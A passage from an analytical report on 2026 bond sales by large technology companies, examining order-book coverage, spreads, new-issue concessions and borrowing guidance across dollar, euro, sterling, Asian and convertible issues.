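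Amazon's July sale may have had a larger effect. Spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, and the companies had more than $360 billion of dollar debt. If the average bond was about as sensitive to spreads as a 10-year bond, holders lost roughly $1.7 billion to $4.3 billion on paper. The sale may not have caused all of that loss, but even a small share would far exceed the $30 million a year that a 12-basis-point concession cost Amazon.

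### Why coverage and price affect each other

Coverage depends on the spread the banks choose, and the spread depends on the orders they receive. It is therefore hard to tell from the final coverage and spread whether demand was strong.

Cutting the spread lowers coverage even when demand stays the same. If Amazon's banks had stopped at a spread of 135 basis points on the 40-year bond in July instead of 125, coverage might have been about 2.1 times instead of 1.6, but Amazon would have paid more. An analyst who looked only at final coverage could therefore conclude that demand was weak when the borrower had pushed for a lower spread.

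*Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) found that investors responded more to the concession, the extra yield on a new bond over existing ones, than to the rest of the bond's spread. Cutting the concession could therefore drive away many orders even if the bond still paid a good spread over Treasuries.

Weak orders can also force a borrower to pay more, as in the El Paso sale. GlobalCapital's *No longer such a thing as a free lunch* gives another example, in which the German bank BayernLB paid a premium of up to 10 basis points, about twice that of similar recent deals, to keep investors in its order book. Generous pricing can then produce respectable coverage, which hides the weak demand that made the higher premium necessary.

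The same problem affects the estimate by Krebbers and colleagues. They used final order books, which investors confirm after they know the terms, so the terms clearly affected the orders. When strong demand allows banks to cut the premium, some investors drop out and final coverage falls. This partly hides the benefit of strong demand, so the true saving may be larger than 1.5 basis points.

Coverage in one sale can also affect the next. Krebbers and colleagues found that companies with unexpectedly large order books tended to return to the market sooner. The median gap between sales in their sample was 13 months, while Amazon returned to the dollar market four months after its record March sale. Amazon needed the money for data centres anyway, so the order book may not have been the reason. But if strong demand encourages companies to borrow again quickly, high coverage in one sale can add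 to the supply of bonds and so lower coverage in later sales.

A fair test of demand would compare orders for the same bond at the same spread on different dates. Amazon's November and July sales come close to this, since each ended with about $40 billion of orders. Amazon's 40-year spread was 40 basis points higher in July, so it had to pay more to attract a similar amount of orders. That increase supports Apollo's inference better than the fall in coverage does.

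## Did coverage stay low after July?

Coverage of hyperscalers' dollar bonds recovered within a month. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds on 6 August, the same amount as Amazon in July, and its orders peaked at 4.6 times that amount, compared with 2.5 times for Amazon. Coverage was also 4.6 times for Microsoft in October and 3.9 times for Meta in November. But spreads stayed wide, with Alphabet paying more than in February and Meta paying far more than in April.

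### Alphabet, 6 August

Orders for Alphabet's bond sale peaked at about $115 billion, behind only Oracle's February sale and Amazon's March sale, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Investors placed these orders even though Alphabet had just raised its 2026 capital budget to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since going public in 2004.

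Alphabet got these orders while selling a larger share of long bonds than Amazon did. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists ten tranches, and the 20-, 30- and 40-year bonds total $10 billion, or 40% of the sale. The same maturities made up 36% of Amazon's sale.

In August, the banks opened Alphabet's 40-year bond at a spread of 155 basis points and cut it to 130. In February, they had cut the spread on its 40-year bond from about 120 to 95. The cut was the same size, and peak coverage was only slightly lower than February's 5 times, but Alphabet had to start and finish 35 basis points higher. It also paid 5 basis points more than Amazon had in July for the same maturity, despite having a better credit rating.

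Press reports give only the peak order book for Alphabet's sale. If Alphabet lost orders at the average rate in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample, its final coverage was about 3.7 times. Amazon's July sale lost about 1.7% of its peak orders for each basis point of tightening, and at that rate Alphabet's 25 basis points of tightening would have left final coverage of about 2.7 times. Alphabet would have had to lose 65% of its peak orders to finish at Amazon's 1.6 times, a much larger share than any of the year's other sales lost.

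Alphabet's peak order book was almost twice as large as Amazon's, and generous opening terms alone do not explain the difference. Outlook Business (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Alphabet's banks first offered up to 40 basis points more than its existing bonds paid. Amazon's longest bonds must have opened with about the same premium, since they still paid roughly 20 basis points over its existing bonds after the banks cut the 40-year spread by 20.

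### What the rebound says about the explanations

The August sale is evidence against the idea that investors across the market had reached their limits on hyperscaler bonds. Funds owned more of these bonds in August than in July, and their holding limits probably did not change in a month.

Limits on individual companies fit the evidence better, though the difference between the two borrowers was not huge. Amazon had sold $52 billion of dollar bonds in the eight months before its July sale. Alphabet had sold $37.5 billion in the nine months before August, and had sold none since February.

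Alphabet also gave investors less reason to wait for its next sale. 李 reported that Alphabet had said through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US twice a year, and that this was its last US sale of 2026. But Amazon had told investors much the same about its dollar borrowing in July, so the message cannot be the main reason for the difference in coverage. A more plausible reason is that investors held back in July for a better price, because those who did got a wider spread from a stronger borrower in August.

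The evidence on whether surprise reduced demand is mixed. Alphabet sold its bonds after publishing its quarterly results, when investors already knew its new spending plans, while Amazon sold a few weeks before publishing its own. Alphabet's sale was probably easier to anticipate, but Nvidia's June sale had also surprised investors, and its orders still peaked at 3.4 times the amount on offer.

Doubts about the borrower explain little here. Alphabet's finances had just worsened, yet its bonds drew nearly twice the orders Amazon's had. Investors could still feel confident about repayment because Alphabet had net cash of about $49 billion and debt of about 0.6 times operating profit, according to The Next Web.

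Padding could have helped orders recover as quickly as they had fallen. True demand for AI bonds is unlikely to have risen from $62 billion to $115 billion in 30 days. The bonds for Meta's El Paso data centre rose on 27 July, their first day of trading, which gave short-term buyers a reason to return. Other investors may then have padded their orders again. Nobody has published the individual orders that would confirm this, and padding cannot explain why Alphabet paid 35 basis points more than in February.

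### How banks changed the sales

By August, banks had begun to run large technology bond sales differently. According to 李's summary of Bloomberg reporting, some borrowers met investors before announcing a sale to test how many bonds the investors would buy and at what price. These meetings are called non-deal roadshows because the company is not officially selling anything yet. They let banks discover weak demand in private, before the order book opens.

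Equinix xScale sold a sterling bond backed by two data centres in Slough, England, and its banks fixed the spread from the start, without initial price talk. As in the El Paso sale, investors had no spread cut to react to, so coverage isn't comparable with that of a sale where the banks cut the spread by 25 basis points.

Favouring pension funds and insurers, as the banks did with the El Paso bond, does not raise coverage, and may lower it if traders expect to receive few bonds and stop ordering. BlackRock also had to offer a higher yield to attract the pension funds and insurers.

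Of the changes, the guidance on future borrowing was the easiest for investors to check. By December, each of the four companies that had given guidance had a record to check it against.

| Company | What it told investors | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | expected to sell no more bonds in 2026 | sold $10bn of dollar bonds on 2 November |
| Meta, April | no more bonds until at least the fourth quarter | sold $15bn of dollar bonds on 3 November |
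| Amazon, July | dollar funding for 2026 complete, any more would be "opportunistic" | sold sterling bonds in September and $13bn of convertible dollar bonds in December |
| Alphabet, August | no more US sales in 2026 | borrowed in at least three other currencies in November |

Meta and Alphabet did what they had said they would. Amazon's guidance had left it free to do almost anything. Oracle's return matters more, because the limit on its borrowing had helped its bonds rally in February. Investors who bought because of that limit saw $10 billion of new bonds nine months later, and have good reason to trust similar guidance less in future.

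Borrowers also left longer gaps between sales. 李 quotes an unnamed banker who expected hyperscalers and data-centre operators to seek $50–60 billion after Labor Day on 7 September, and who said the total would have been higher if some had not postponed their plans. But none of the five hyperscalers sold ordinary dollar bonds for 12 weeks after Alphabet's sale. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives a total of $182 billion for their US sales up to 29 October, which is exactly the sum of their seven sales from February to October.

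### Two markets in September

By September, investors were treating AI companies and other borrowers differently. The Reuters story *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, published on 22 September, described a market that had "split in two", with investors cautious about AI bonds but bidding strongly for those of traditional borrowers such as banks and industrial companies. Spreads on non-AI bonds were close to historic lows. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said some pharmaceutical and insurance companies had raised money for acquisitions with little or no concession.

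US corporate issuance rose 30% from a year earlier to $1.9 trillion in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures from the trade group SIFMA in the same story, so companies outside AI were not benefiting from a shortage of bonds. The five hyperscalers' share of US investment-grade bond supply rose from 6% in 2025 to 11% in 2026 up to the end of July, according to calculations by the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

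Reuters' example of strong demand outside AI was Aon's sale, which was covered 4.8 times. Its example of a weak sale was Alphabet's in August, which was covered almost as well, at 4.6 times. Reuters chose that sale because BNY considered the concession large. The split between AI and other borrowers was in what the companies had to pay, which coverage alone would not have shown.

### Five sales in a week

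Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Meta sold about $67 billion of bonds between 29 October and 4 November. Microsoft, Oracle and Meta sold $50 billion of dollar bonds, and Alphabet and Meta sold €15 billion (about $16.8 billion) of euro bonds. The table shows the dollar sales and, for comparison, Alphabet's August sale. Spreads are in basis points.

| Dollar sale | Bonds sold | Orders | Coverage | Opening spread on the longest bond | Final spread |
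|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 6 August | $25bn | $115bn (peak) | 4.6 times | 155 (40-year) | 130 |
| Microsoft, 29 October | $25bn | $115bn (peak or final not stated) | 4.6 times | 135 (40-year) | 105 |
| Oracle, 2 November | $10bn | – | – | about 360 (20-year) | – |
| Meta, 3 November | $15bn | $58bn (peak) | 3.9 times | about 250 (30-year) | 220 |

Microsoft had not sold bonds since 2017, and it is one of only two American companies with the top AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that Brett Kozlowski of GW&K expected strong demand for such rare long bonds at yields above 6%. He also thought the sale showed an appetite for a wider choice of borrowers, even though heavy supply was causing problems. Few funds can have held much Microsoft debt, so his view fits the idea that investors were short of room for particular companies'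 bonds, not for AI bonds in general.

Microsoft's pricing also mattered. The banks' opening spread on its 40-year bond was in line with similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, even though both companies have lower credit ratings, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Nvidia, another cash-rich company that rarely borrows, had drawn weaker coverage in June, when its 30-year bond paid a spread of about 65 basis points, compared with 95 on Microsoft's 30-year bond.

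A rough estimate of Microsoft's concession is 21 basis points, based on its existing bond due in 2057, which was trading at a spread of 74 that week. The true figure may be lower, because the old bond pays only 4.5% interest and so trades well below face value, which makes it an imperfect comparison. The old bond's spread had already widened by about 15 basis points during October, so Microsoft was selling into a weakening market. Spreads on the new 5-, 10- and 30-year bonds widened by 2 to 3 basis points the next morning, after disappointing news from Amazon and Intel.

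Jack Janasiewicz, a portfolio manager at Natixis, told Bloomberg that credit markets were sorting winners from losers, and that the market was open "but not for everyone". Oracle's sale four days later supports his first point. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026) reports that the banks opened its 20-year bond at a spread of about 360 basis points. The equivalent bond in February opened at 200 and priced at 170.

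The final interest rates on Oracle's bonds ranged from 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). If the highest rate was for the 20-year bond, its final spread was roughly 335 basis points, about twice the February spread. Oracle also sold $10 billion of shares at 11.2% below their last closing price before the sale. The press has not reported an order total for the bonds, but their price shows that investors wanted much more compensation for lending to Oracle. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years had risen to about 275 basis points a year, from a record 203 in July.

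Doubts about the borrower had become much more important by November, at least for Oracle. Its long bonds cost over 150 basis points more than in February. General oversupply cannot explain an increase that large, because Alphabet's long bonds had cost 35 basis points more in August and Microsoft could still borrow for 40 years at a spread of 105 basis points.

### Meta sold at the same coverage for a much higher price

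Orders for Meta's dollar sale on 3 November peaked at $58 billion for $15 billion of bonds. That was coverage of 3.9 times, almost the same as the 3.8 times for its April sale. 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) notes that this was close to the average peak for large American technology companies in 2026.

But Meta was selling 40% fewer bonds and paying much more. Its longest bond, due in 2056, priced at a spread of 220 basis points. The banks had cut the spread by 30 basis points, but it was still almost 90 higher than in April. That increase costs Meta nearly $9 million a year on every $1 billion it borrows at that maturity. The spread was also higher than the 175 basis points SpaceX paid on its 30-year bond in June, although SpaceX had a much lower credit rating.

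Meta's free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter, at minus $2.1 billion. S&P kept Meta's AA- rating but changed the outlook from stable to negative (정, 2026, *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*). Meta was also working on plans to raise up to $97.5 billion more, partly by selling shares. Both supply and credit quality could therefore have raised Meta's borrowing costs, and the dollar sale doesn't show how much each contributed.

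Meta sold euro bonds for the first time the next day. That sale offers another comparison because the borrower was the same, but investors did not already own any of its euro bonds.

| Sale outside the dollar market | Bonds sold | Value in US dollars | Orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sterling, 9 September | £4.25bn | $5.8bn | over £12bn | 2.8 times |
| Alphabet, euros, 2 November | €6bn | $6.7bn | over €17bn | 2.8 times |
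| Meta, euros, 4 November | €9bn | $10.1bn | €53bn | 5.9 times |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars, 20 November | C$6bn | $4.2bn | – | – |

The reports do not specify whether these order totals are peak or final figures. Amazon's total comes from Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026), and Alphabet's euro total comes from a bank memo reported in Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026). Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) covers the Canadian sale.

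Meta's €53 billion of orders were the most for any corporate bond sale in Europe, compared with €31 billion for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Orders were also much higher relative to the amount sold than for Meta's dollar bonds the day before. This supports the view that investors' existing holdings matter. But price mattered too, and Bloomberg thought Meta had offered yields that even investors wary of AI found hard to ignore.

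Alphabet is the safer borrower, yet its euro coverage two days earlier was less than half of Meta's. Alphabet had to pay clearly higher yields than in May, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026). Meta, which drew a record order book that week, still offered investors much more generous pricing. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, argued that the pricing gap reflected a deeper worry about how companies would fund AI.

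### Hong Kong, Singapore and convertible bonds

Alphabet began selling its first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds on 12 November. Early orders were worth about US$5 billion, but much of that came from the banks running the sales. The table uses the order totals and planned minimum sizes in AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026).

| | Hong Kong dollars | Singapore dollars |
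|---|---|---|
| Planned minimum size | HK$8bn | S$1.5bn |
| All early orders | over HK$24bn | over S$2.5bn |
| Orders from the banks running the sale | HK$12.78bn | S$0.79bn |
| Coverage with the banks' orders | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Coverage without them | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

The banks may have wanted some of these bonds as investments, so leaving out all their orders probably understates demand. The totals also predate the final sizes and yields, and more orders could have arrived later in the day. Still, coverage in Hong Kong falls by more than half without the banks' orders. Neither sale shows that Alphabet had found a large new group of investors in Asia.

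Amazon returned to dollar borrowing on 1 December with $13 billion of convertible bonds, which buyers can exchange for shares under certain conditions. The bonds pay 0.75% interest and mature in January 2030. The initial conversion price is about $341 a share, 30% above the share price that day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Buyers accept the low interest because they could profit if Amazon's shares rise far enough, so the rate can't be compared with the yields on its ordinary bonds.

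Amazon would owe about $500 million more in interest a year if it paid 4.625%, the rate on Alphabet's ordinary bonds due in 2029. However, Amazon planned to spend about $1.39 billion on contracts to limit the dilution of its shareholders, which would use up most of the interest saved by 2030. The sale still lets Amazon borrow from investors who want a stake in its shares, without relying on the bond funds that cut their orders in July.
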